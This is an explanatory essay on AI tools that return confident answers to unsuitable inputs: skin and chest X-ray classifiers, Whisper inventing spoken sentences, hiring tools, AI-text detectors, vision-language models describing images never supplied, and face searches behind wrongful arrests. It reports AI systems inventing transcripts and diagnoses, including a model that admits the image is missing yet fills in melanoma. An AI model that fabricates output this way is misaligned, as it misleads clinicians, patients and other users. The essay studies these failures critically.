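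### A skin classifier with three answers

In *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for photographs taken in South Korean emergency departments, where a dermatologist is often unavailable at night. Its three labels are urticaria (hives), herpes zoster (shingles) and cellulitis (a bacterial skin infection). They developed it with 6,000 images and tested it on 100 from a different hospital. The classifier got 96 right, while three nurses working without it got between 73 and 75.

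A patient with a drug rash, contact dermatitis or deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot that can resemble cellulitis) would still receive one of the three labels, all of which would be wrong. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test it. They found their images by searching hospital records for the three diagnoses and did not record how many patients came in with other skin conditions.

That missing number could matter more than the 96%. If one patient in five had some other disease, a classifier that was right 96% of the time on the three diseases it covers would be right for only about 77% of all patients.

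One defence is to withhold answers when the classifier's confidence is low. The classifier assigned probabilities of 0.69, 0.73, 0.97 and 1.00 to its four wrong answers. With a threshold of 0.80, it would have deferred six images to a human, including two of the errors. A threshold of 0.99 would have deferred twelve images and caught three errors. No threshold that Lee and colleagues tried caught the fourth, a case of shingles that the classifier labelled as hives with a probability of 1.00. A map of the regions that influenced this answer highlighted the background skin instead of the rash.

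These errors were all on diseases the classifier had learned, so they don't indicate how confident it would be about a disease it had never seen. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) tested this on similar models in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*. They trained models to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles, and then showed them two other kinds of growth, actinic and seborrheic keratoses. The main model was less confident on these than on moles, but its confidence was statistically indistinguishable from its confidence on melanomas. A confidence threshold low enough to keep the melanoma diagnoses would therefore have let many of the unfamiliar growths through. Young and colleagues also trained models with an option to decline, but these rejected the unfamiliar growths no more often than they rejected melanomas.

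Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody should use their classifier as a stand-alone triage tool. They plan a further study with an "other" category that includes common lookalike conditions.

### The right kind of image from a different place

An image of the right kind can also differ from the training data. Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroPlast*, trained a research model on magnified skin photographs from Vienna and tested it, without retraining, on photographs from Barcelona. Its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and its sensitivity to melanoma (the share of melanomas it identified) fell from 45.2% to 18.6%.

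The model already performed poorly in Vienna, where it missed more than half the melanomas. This was not apparent from its accuracy of 81.7% because about 67% of the Vienna images showed harmless moles. That figure was also slightly inflated, since some photographs of the same growth appeared in both the training and the test data. When Vaussenat and colleagues kept all photographs of each growth in one set or the other, accuracy in Vienna was 79.5%. The comparison with Barcelona should probably use this lower figure, which still leaves a fall of about 14 percentage points.

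Vaussenat and colleagues also trained a model to find pneumonia in chest X-rays of children from Guangzhou, China, and tested it on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. It caught 99.4% of the pneumonia cases but flagged about 41% of the normal chests. They describe both models as benchmark artifacts that are not ready for clinical use.

Lunit INSIGHT CXR, by contrast, is a commercial product trained on 262,445 chest X-rays of adults and certified in Europe for patients aged 14 and over. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) ran it on stored X-rays of 958 children aged 2 to 14 at a hospital in Freiburg, Germany. Its maker, Lunit, gave technical support and is listed among the authors' affiliations, but according to the paper the company had no part in the design or analysis.

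The tool did fairly well. It correctly flagged 175 of the 200 X-rays that showed a relevant abnormality and wrongly flagged 134 of the 758 that did not. False alarms were much more common among children under 7, perhaps because the thymus, a gland that is large in early childhood, can look like an enlarged heart.

The software gives each finding a score from 0 to 100 and treats anything above 15 as positive, a cut-off that suits adults. Agarwal and colleagues found that 44.5 worked better for the children. It reduced false alarms to about 58 but raised missed abnormalities from 25 to 40. They chose this cut-off and measured its performance on the same children, so it might do a little worse on new ones.

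An earlier study of the same tool, *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (2022), included babies. The tool found 67.2% of the abnormalities across 2,273 X-rays, and 86.4% when the researchers excluded children aged 2 or younger and diagnoses of an enlarged heart.

One child in the Freiburg study had a malformation of blood and lymph vessels in the chest wall. The tool marked the right area but labelled it as fluid around the lung and consolidation, which usually means an infected lung. A new cut-off can't correct this error because the tool has no label for the malformation. X-rays from a single hospital can therefore include both modest differences from the expected input, such as a smaller chest, and conditions the tool has no label for.

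### Transcribing silence

Whisper, a free speech recognition model from OpenAI, converts recorded speech into text in 99 languages. Every recording also contains stretches without speech. In spring 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 short recordings of people describing pictures or retelling stories (*Careless Whisper*, 2024). Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In 187 recordings, or 1.4%, Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken.

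One speaker talked about a boy taking an umbrella, and the transcript added a "terror knife" and a number of killings. Other transcripts included lines thanking viewers for watching or directing them to websites. Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the invented passages as harmful because they described violence, made up facts about people, or implied a false authority.

Whisper invented text somewhat more often for speakers with aphasia (1.7% of recordings, against 1.2% for the others), and more often when a larger share of the recording contained no speech. When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings through Whisper again in December 2023, after an update, only 12 still produced invented text. Five other companies' services invented nothing on the same recordings, but this comparison is unfair to Whisper because the researchers had selected recordings on which it had failed.

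The recordings averaged only ten seconds, so at a rate of 1.4%, an hour of audio would contain about five invented passages. This may help to explain why a University of Michigan researcher found invented text in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings (Burke and Schellmann, 2024, *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*). Unfamiliar speech may add to the problem, though the evidence is limited. In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations contained invented sentences. In one, a woman was describing her mother's death, and Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much." The researchers could not find a pattern in when this happened.

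Clinics have used Whisper despite OpenAI's warning against using it in "high-risk domains". Burke and Schellmann found that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had adopted a tool from Nabla, a company that had adapted Whisper to medical language. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. The company said that it knew about the invented text and was working to reduce it, and that clinicians had to review and approve each note. But the tool deleted the original audio, so a clinician who doubted a sentence could not check it against the recording.

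Burke and Schellmann did not report a patient harmed by an invented sentence. Such a case would be hard to find, because medical visits are confidential and the recordings no longer exist.

Newer versions of Whisper still produce words when nobody is speaking. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested the large-v3 version on clips without speech. It wrote words for 26 of 42 clips of faint background noise from an empty room, 97% of 600 music clips, and 90% of 1,168 clips of other non-speech sounds. For the rest it wrote at least a full stop, so it never gave the correct output, an empty transcript. Large-v3 is still downloaded about 4.6 million times a month.

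These rates are for the model without some safeguards that developers can add, such as a separate program that detects speech and removes the silent parts. Estimates vary with the sounds and settings. Barański and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that adjusting Whisper's own settings helped only a little. Their tests produced a lower rate for large-v3, which wrote text for 40.3% of non-speech inputs, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026).

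Developers can train Whisper to output no text when there is no speech, but it may then fail to transcribe real speech. Zolkepli compared the original model with a Malaysian version that had non-speech audio added to its training data. He then trained his own versions on both non-speech audio and recordings in which a voice actually speaks the phrases that Whisper tends to invent.

| Model | Wrote words over room noise | Recovered phrases that were really spoken |
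|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 69.8% |
| Malaysian version | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| Zolkepli's best version | 2.4% | 82.7% |

The last row is encouraging, but its 2.4% is one clip out of 42. The spoken phrases in the test were also synthetic and came from the same collection as those in the training data, so the model had an advantage on them. On a harder set of real recordings without voices, Zolkepli's best version still wrote words 47.8% of the time.

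### An English test taken in German

MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* describes how the journalist Hilke Schellmann applied for a fake office job through two automated interview tools in 2021. One of them, Curious Thing, interviewed her by phone and gave her 8.5 out of 9 for English when she answered normally. When she answered every question by reading aloud from the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics, it gave her 6 out of 9 for English. She repeated the interview and got the same score.

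The second tool, MyInterview, assessed personality from video answers and estimated how well each candidate matched what the employer wanted. It rated the German reading as a 73% match, which put Schellmann in the top half of the test's applicants. It transcribed the German as English nonsense that began "So humidity is desk a beat-up." A psychologist working with MyInterview said the software had inferred Schellmann's personality traits from her voice instead of the content of her answers.

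If that explanation is right, the language was only part of the problem. An encyclopedia entry read in English would have been equally irrelevant to the job, and the software might have scored it just as well. Schellmann did not try this, so the test can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar language from the effect of useless content. Fred Oswald, a professor of organizational psychology at Rice University, told MIT Technology Review that intonation is not a reliable sign of personality. If he is right, a normal interview in English would not have given this part of the software good evidence either.

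In Welcome to the Jungle's *Hilke Schellmann exposes the flaws in AI*, Schellmann recalled vendors telling her that employers would get an error message if a tool could not decipher someone's speech. Curious Thing's chief technology officer said nobody had tested the system in German and called the result an "extremely valuable data point". No employer acted on these scores, but the same software could process a low-quality transcript of a real applicant with a strong accent without giving an error message.

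### Essays that detectors mistook for AI

AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Many rely on how predictable the words are, since language models tend to choose likely ones. People writing in a second language often do too, because they have a smaller vocabulary.

In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors of AI-generated text on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61.3% of these essays as AI-generated, though they were far more accurate on essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share labelled as AI-generated fell to 11.6%.

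The sample was small and the detectors date from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to newer products. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy. It had advised people to use the detector only on English text and warned that it was very unreliable on passages shorter than 1,000 characters.

### Modest shifts and inputs of the wrong kind

In each of these cases the tool returned an answer in its usual format, much as a face search without a threshold returns candidate matches for a sketch. But a correct answer was possible in only some of the cases.

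| Tool and input | Correct output | Could the tool produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna skin model, Barcelona photograph | The diagnosis | Yes, if it is one of the model's seven categories |
| Adult chest tool, child's X-ray | The child's abnormalities | Yes, for those on its list |
| AI-text detector, non-native writer's essay | "Human" | Yes |
| Whisper, silence | An empty transcript | In principle |
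| Three-disease classifier, drug rash | "None of these" | No |
| Bone-age model, shoulder X-ray | "No hand" | No |

When one of a tool's possible outputs is correct, developers can collect examples, measure how often the tool gets them wrong, and adjust it, as Agarwal and colleagues did with the cut-off for children. But any age that a hand X-ray model gives for a shoulder X-ray is wrong, and training the model on more hands won't change that. Its developers have to add another possible output or a separate check on the image.

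An input of the right kind can be at least as dangerous as one of the wrong kind if the model's mistakes on it are harder to notice. A radiologist who sees a bone age printed next to a shoulder X-ray will probably notice the mistake. But a skin photograph from Barcelona looks ordinary to a doctor, who has no visible reason to suspect that the model misses four out of five melanomas there. The three-disease classifier combines the two problems, because a drug rash is the wrong kind of input for it and the staff most likely to rely on it can't reliably tell one rash from another.

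How often these mismatches happen in practice is largely unknown. Researchers or journalists deliberately supplied the shoulder X-rays, the German answers and the TOEFL essays. Whisper is the clearest case of a mismatch in routine use. Its users can supply unsuitable input without choosing to, because almost every conversation contains pauses.

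## Why does a system answer when the input cannot support an answer?

A skin classifier, a face search and a vision-language chatbot can all return an ordinary-looking answer to an unsuitable input, but for different reasons. The classifier must pick from a fixed list of labels. The search sorts the gallery by similarity, so some face always ranks first. The chatbot generates free text and could report that the image is missing or wrong, so its failures are harder to explain.

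### A classifier has to pick a label

Suppose a nurse gives a photo of a drug rash to the skin classifier with three labels. If its network has learned to associate widespread red patches with hives, the raw scores might look like this:

| Label | Score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hives | 3 | 20.1 | 84.4% |
| Shingles | 1 | 2.7 | 11.4% |
| Cellulitis | 0 | 1.0 | 4.2% |

Each probability is exp(z) divided by the total, 23.8, so the 84.4% measures only how much better hives fits than shingles or cellulitis, and it could be this high even if hives fits badly.

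The system can also assign higher confidence to an unfamiliar image than to a typical one. For example, if the rash is unusually extensive and the scores double to 6, 2 and 0, the probability of hives rises to 98%.

The network could give a drug rash three equal scores, for a confidence of only 33%, but it isn't trained to do so. For each training image, the training software computes a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct label, and adjusts the network to reduce the loss. Every training image shows one of the three diseases, so the network scores a drug rash using the features it learned for telling those diseases apart.

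Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. One system they tested was a set of simple yes-or-no classifiers for chest X-rays, one for each finding, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. The classifiers were right 72.2% of the time on real X-rays. When the researchers replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat, the classifiers answered yes to 84.0% of 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present. Most of the classifiers must have answered yes for the cat, though the exact percentage depends on how often the questions asked about each finding, because each classifier presumably gave the same answer every time.

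### A search has to rank the gallery

In a face search without a threshold, a wrong first candidate will score higher as the gallery grows. With Cooper and Farid's figures for photos of different people (a mean similarity of 0.04, a standard deviation of 0.08 and a normal distribution), the best match among 1,000 strangers would typically score about 0.29, and the best among a million about 0.42. The larger gallery gives more chances for a high score, even though the strangers in it are no more similar to the probe on average.

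With a threshold, the number of wrong names to expect is

expected false matches = N × f

where N is the number of strangers in the gallery and f is the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. With a million strangers and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the search will return about 100 wrong names. The rate sounds strict because it describes a single comparison, and the search makes a million of them.

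Those 100 wrong names can easily obscure the right one. Suppose the suspect has an even chance of being in the gallery, and the search finds an enrolled person nine times out of ten. On average, it will return 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 correct names along with the 100 wrong ones, so over many searches only about one name in 220 would be right. At a false match rate of one in a million, the search would return one wrong name on average, and 31% of the names would be right. When a detective searches with a lookalike's photo, the share of correct names can be close to zero at either rate.

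The false match rate also depends on the kind of picture. On Cooper and Farid's figures, a threshold of 0.42 gives about one false match per million comparisons between ordinary photos. If an artist tended to draw generic faces, and this raised the average similarity with strangers by one standard deviation, from 0.04 to 0.12, the same threshold would give about 88 false matches per million. If drawings instead lowered the average by the same amount, to −0.04, there would be almost no false matches.

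It is unclear which of these better describes sketches. Cuellar and colleagues found that blur lowered the scores of strangers, but a sketch can be sharp. The Michigan State and NIST tests counted how often the right person appeared in a list of fixed length, so they don't provide a false match rate. An operator who applies a false match rate from passport-style photos to a sketch is therefore guessing.

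### Describing an image that nobody sent

A vision-language model that receives no image can always say so. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, measured how often models do this. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, licence plates and paintings, and sent them to models without any images. The questions did not indicate that an image was missing. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray".

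Asadi and colleagues call it a mirage when a model describes an image it was not given without expressing doubt. They used GPT-5 to judge the answers. The models they tested included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and on average these produced mirages more than 60% of the time. GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle when asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and reported 98 people in a crowd.

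Some common instructions made this worse. When Asadi and colleagues added a typical evaluation prompt with the instruction to "base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time, perhaps because the instruction implies that there is visual evidence. A false note that the message had one attachment also raised the rate. The note had a similar effect in the companies' chat apps, where the models were otherwise more likely to detect that the image was missing.

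To find out what the imaginary images contained, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a picture of a mole, 200 times each. Each request included the false note about an attachment. "Normal" and no diagnosis at all were both common answers, but diseases together outnumbered them. Some of the diagnoses, such as a severe type of heart attack, would have called for immediate action.

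This tilt towards serious illness could matter if a hospital's software failed to pass an image to the model. But Asadi and colleagues measured it in only one model, with a prompt in which a patient asked for a "final diagnosis", and people who ask for one are often ill. When the researchers asked GPT-5 whether a nonexistent chest X-ray showed anything abnormal, it reported no acute abnormality.

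Telling a model that the image is missing also changes its answers. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks without their images. In one condition they did not mention this, and in the other they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the model was told. On the benchmark that covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy was lower in 23, higher in 5 and the same in 2.

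This is surprising, since the note gave the model true information. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the text when told to guess, but also exploits hidden patterns in the questions when it assumes there is an image. Exploiting these patterns would help explain why models kept 70–80% of their usual benchmark scores without images. This may be right, but they tested one model with one wording, and almost any change to a prompt can affect accuracy, so the result is weak evidence that the model works in two separate ways.

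### Do newer models notice?

Whether a system answers when the input cannot support an answer depends heavily on the model and the prompt. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from 1,116 questions about laboratory science and gave the questions to 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. The models pointed out that visual evidence was missing and withheld an answer in only 9.2% of 31,248 cases. The rate varied widely between models.

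The test was harsh because the prompt told the models to read the "images carefully" and provide a final answer, though people who use these models for real work often ask for a definite answer too. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the text also contained clues, so a model may have answered from those without imagining an image.

Models can do much better when the answer format lets them report the problem. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test about visible flaws in AI-generated pictures, offered "no image was provided" as a multiple-choice answer. With the pictures removed, GPT-5.4 chose this option for all 950 questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose it for only 32.1%.

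Whether a model refuses also depends on the type of question. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Gemma-4-31B received questions without an image and refused 293 of 300 on spatial reasoning, but only 21 of 700 on counting. Three other open models, Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B, refused none of the questions. Larger models do not always refuse more often. *JMed48k* (2026) found that GPT-5 refused 11.2% of Japanese medical licensing questions given without their images, while the smaller GPT-5 mini refused 20.3%. The other models in the test almost never refused.

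Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, reused the false note about an attachment and asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for diagnoses. The models had to fill in a form but could leave the diagnosis field empty. Most of the 11,700 requests also gave the patient's age, sex and race. According to Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, the models invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases.

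The results behind that average varied widely. Vohra combined 12 patient descriptions with three types of image, and GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses in all 36 combinations. Claude did so in 6, and Gemini rarely did so in any. When a supposed 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 requests. When Vohra changed the words to "skin lesion", Claude refused all 100.

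In 62 of those 94 cases, Claude acknowledged in its explanation that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. Hospital software that read only that field would pass on the diagnosis without the warning.

An operator may also attach the wrong image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, using blank images, images of the right kind but unrelated to the question, and images of an entirely different kind. The models answered as if the image supported the question in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because their AI judge counted more such answers than human reviewers did.

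The model with the lowest mirage rate, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, produced mirages for 73.9% of blank images, 37.5% of wrong images of the right kind and 23.7% of images of a different kind. On a separate set of questions, an instruction to rely on the evidence reduced its overall rate from 44.7% to 31.2%, while an instruction to answer directly raised it to 89.9%. Asadi and colleagues found the opposite effect for an instruction to rely on the evidence. One possible reason for the difference is that Ahmed and colleagues always supplied an image of some sort, so the model had something to check.

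### When ignoring the image costs little

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Each training example contains an image V, a question Q and a correct answer A. As with the skin classifier, the model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is now the probability it gives to the correct answer:

loss = average of −ln p(A | Q, V)

The lowest loss any model can reach is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the model has both the question and the image. H stands for entropy, which is zero when the answer is certain. A model that ignores the image can get no lower than H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains with the question alone. The first proposition of Ahmed and colleagues is that the difference between the two is

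H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between the answer and the image. This is the average amount by which the image reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the question.

Suppose the question is always "Is there a fracture?", the answer is yes for 95% of the training images, and the image always settles the matter. A model that reads the image perfectly has a loss of 0. One that ignores it and always gives "yes" a probability of 95% has a loss of

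−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20

If half the answers were yes, a model that ignored the image would have a loss of 0.69. So the more predictable the answer is from the question, the less a model can reduce its training loss by learning to read the image.

Ignoring the image still makes predictions worse in this example, so the best possible model does use it. Ahmed and colleagues state that their proof does not show that training produces a model that ignores the image. They suspect that it often does, because developers usually build a vision-language model on top of a language model that is already good at predicting answers from text, which would leave the visual part with few errors to learn from. This is a hypothesis about training, and the proposition does not depend on it.

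Ahmed and colleagues also compared how much images improve models' accuracy with how often the models answer when the images are missing. They put 4,751 questions to five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout. For questions about scanned documents, the image raised accuracy by 77 percentage points, and the models answered 39% of the time without it. For a set of expert medical questions, the image raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and the models answered 80% of the time without it.

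One would expect this if models learn to answer from the text wherever the text is enough. But the medical questions were multiple-choice, while nearly all the document questions were open-ended. When Ahmed and colleagues compared questions of the same format, the relationship almost disappeared. A list of options may itself encourage a model to pick one.

### Models that ignore the X-ray

Lotfinia and colleagues tested directly whether finished models use the image. They asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For the questions about whether a finding was present, they repeated the question with another patient's X-ray. A correct answer should have changed if the two X-rays differed on that finding and stayed the same otherwise. The table shows how many of each system's originally correct answers changed.

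| System | New X-ray differs on the finding | New X-ray agrees on the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reader | 100% | 0% |
| X-ray classifiers (no text) | 59.5% | 17.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when the finding changed. The other systems used the image, but they left about half of their previously correct answers unchanged when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer.

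Lotfinia and colleagues also tested MedGemma-27B-text, a medical language model, without giving it any images. It answered 55.3% of all the questions correctly, more than LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) or Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%). On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% because its answer was nearly always yes. A developer who looked only at that score might conclude the model was good at reading X-rays.

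The study shows that models can ignore an image even when they are given one. It does not establish why, because Lotfinia and colleagues tested already trained models and did not vary their training. LLaVA-Med-7B may ignore X-rays because training penalized this only slightly, or because its visual component is too weak to help.

A model can use images without noticing when one is missing. Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B both used the X-rays they were given. Without an image, Gemma declined every question about a finding, while Qwen still answered yes or no. Gemma also usually declined when the image showed a cat, explaining that "there is no chest". The penalty for ignoring an image can't explain Qwen's answers, because Qwen had learned to use images.

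### Inputs that training never scores

Ahmed and colleagues' second proposition is that if every training example contains an image that fits its question, the training loss does not depend on how the model responds to missing or wrong images. The loss is an average over training examples, so two models that behave identically on those examples have the same loss, even if one invents a diagnosis from a blank picture and the other declines to answer.

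This much follows almost directly from the definition of the loss. It leaves open why a model gives a plausible diagnosis instead of nonsense. Here Ahmed and colleagues make an assumption, which is that the model answers as if it were averaging over the images that would normally accompany the question:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

In this formula, p(a | q, v) is the probability of answer a to question q with image v, and p̂(v | q) is the probability of that image given the question, estimated from the training data. If one kind of image is much more likely than the rest, the model answers as though it had received that kind of image. Ahmed and colleagues add that people tend to collect images because they show something noteworthy. A typical training image for a question about a mole might therefore show a dangerous one, which would explain the serious diagnoses that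 Gemini 3 Pro produced.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The best model that ignores the image has a loss only I(A; V \| Q) above the minimum | Proved for a model that can represent any set of probabilities |
| Training tends to produce models that ignore the image | Hypothesis |
| The loss does not depend on responses to missing or wrong images | Proved, provided the training data contain none |
| The model answers as if averaging over likely images | Assumed |
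| Alarming images are common in the training data, which makes the answers alarming | Assumed, though it fits the results for Gemini 3 Pro |

One of the paper's experiments supports the idea that the training examples matter. Before further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 44.7% of blank or wrong images. After further training only on questions with the correct images, it produced them for 96.4%. Adding blank images and teaching the model to decline those eliminated mirages on blank images, but the rate for wrong images was still 91.6%. The paper's training method therefore includes both blank and wrong images.

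The condition in the third row of the table may not hold for every commercial model. Researchers have published sets of visual questions that cannot be answered from the picture, and developers can train models on them. GPT-5.4's perfect score when it could choose "no image was provided" may reflect such training.

The averaging assumption is harder to test. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for signs of mirages in a model's internal activity. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the paper proposes that mirages may occur because the model forms something like an internal image or because it follows biases in the text. The averaging formula describes only the model's answers, so it could be accurate in either case.

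Vohra's results partly fit the formula, because the invented diagnoses changed with the description of the patient, as they would if each description called up different images. When asked about a chest X-ray of a 32-year-old Black patient, GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 77% of the time, although it had no evidence about the patient's lungs. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black adults in the United States, and Vohra notes that the experiment can't distinguish a bias in the training data from an accurate estimate of how common the disease is.

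The formula fits Claude's response to "mole" and "lesion" less well. The two words should bring up similar images, so averaging over those images should give similar answers, yet the number of diagnoses fell from 94 to none. The formula may describe what a model invents once it starts to answer, while something more sensitive to wording determines whether it answers.

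## Why do operators trust the result?

A face search returns names, photographs and scores in the same layout whether the starting picture is good or bad. Nothing on the screen shows the operator that the lips in the probe image came from a stranger, so the operator has to judge the answer by other signs, such as how well the system has worked before.

Even a careful operator can trust a result too much. A detective who has seen a face matcher succeed in nine out of ten searches with clear photos has good reason to trust it with the next clear photo. That record is little evidence that it will work on a sketch, but nothing in the output indicates this.

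### What a reviewer can check

Many police departments describe search results as possible matches that a person must review. If a detective edited the photo used for the search, the score also reflects the added parts, so the reviewer should compare the candidate with the original photo, as NIST advises. A sketch has no original photo, so the reviewer can confirm that a candidate resembles the drawing, which is roughly what the software already measured, but can't check whether the drawing resembles the suspect.

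The comparison is hard even with a real photograph. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports that the average person has an error rate of 20% to 30% with unfamiliar faces under favourable laboratory conditions. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) notes that professional examiners have averaged about 30% errors on simulated searches, even with better images than police usually have. It also cites a finding that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

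### From a lead to an arrest

Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over an arrest that began with a face search. The American Civil Liberties Union represents him, and its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) presents only his side's allegations but describes each step in unusual detail.

In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a young girl to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer photographed the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The suspect's face was turned away from the camera and partly in shadow. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran pictures of the suspect, apparently the officer's photographs, through face recognition and reported that Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, was a "93% match on facial features". The sergeant allegedly did not mention how many other candidates the search had returned or their scores.

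The investigating officer phoned Dillon, who denied everything and mentioned a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Police then showed the restaurant's manager six photos, including Dillon's. The incident had happened more than two months earlier, and she had been busy at the time, but she knew the suspect as a regular customer. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure.

The warrant application presented the search and the lineup as agreeing. It left out Dillon's denial, how far away he lived and the manager's description of the suspect as a regular. It also left out a check of licence plate readers, which had found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the incident. A judge signed the warrant, and Dillon spent a night in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*.

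The Jacksonville Beach police had a written policy that search results were "strictly investigative leads". According to the ACLU complaint, the policy did not specify what other evidence officers needed before a lineup or a warrant application. A New York police memo from 2012 similarly required "additional investigative steps" before an arrest but didn't define them or require them to be independent of the search.

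Officers can satisfy a rule like that with very little evidence. In one New York case, according to a defence motion, police texted a witness a single photo from a search and asked, "Is this the guy…?" The witness agreed, and that was the only confirmation before the arrest. In Washington, D.C., an officer showed a witness a printout of one possible match. The only other evidence in the warrant application was a social media post about the person's possible birthday.

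### Why a lineup can repeat the search's mistake

A proper lineup has more safeguards than a text message, but it may not be independent of the search either. It protects an innocent suspect by including fillers, people whom police know to be innocent. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* explains that plausible fillers draw mistaken choices away from the suspect. Face recognition weakens this protection because it selects a suspect for resembling the culprit. Police then choose fillers who resemble the suspect, so the fillers will probably look less like the culprit than the suspect does.

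How much an identification should count depends on how often the witness would also pick an innocent person:

odds after = odds before × P(picked | guilty) / P(picked | innocent)

Suppose a witness viewing a lineup picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by 6. If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom the witness would pick 40% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.5. In the earlier example, where 31% of the names returned by the search were right, a pick from the first lineup would raise the chance of guilt to 73%, and a pick from the second would raise it to 40%.

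*Unfair Lineups Make Witnesses More Likely to Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects*, an experiment with 8,925 people, compared fair lineups with ones in which a distinctive suspect stood out. People were more willing to pick the suspect who stood out, which supports the general point. The experiment did not use suspects whom an algorithm had chosen for their likeness.

A sketch makes the overlap worse if the witness who described the face also views the lineup. The search selects someone who resembles the face the witness remembers, and the witness then recognises that person. An error in the witness's memory can therefore produce both the lead and its confirmation.

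According to the ACLU complaint, 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States followed incorrect face searches. In more than half, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a set of photos. One of those arrested, Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft in Jacksonville that investigators later determined he did not commit, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*.

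### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. Stewart and Kukucka tested it with 149 members of the public, who compared a surveillance image of a criminal with three presumably innocent candidates from a supposed face search. Each candidate received a random confidence score of 98, 90 or 84 in one task and a random piece of background information in the other.

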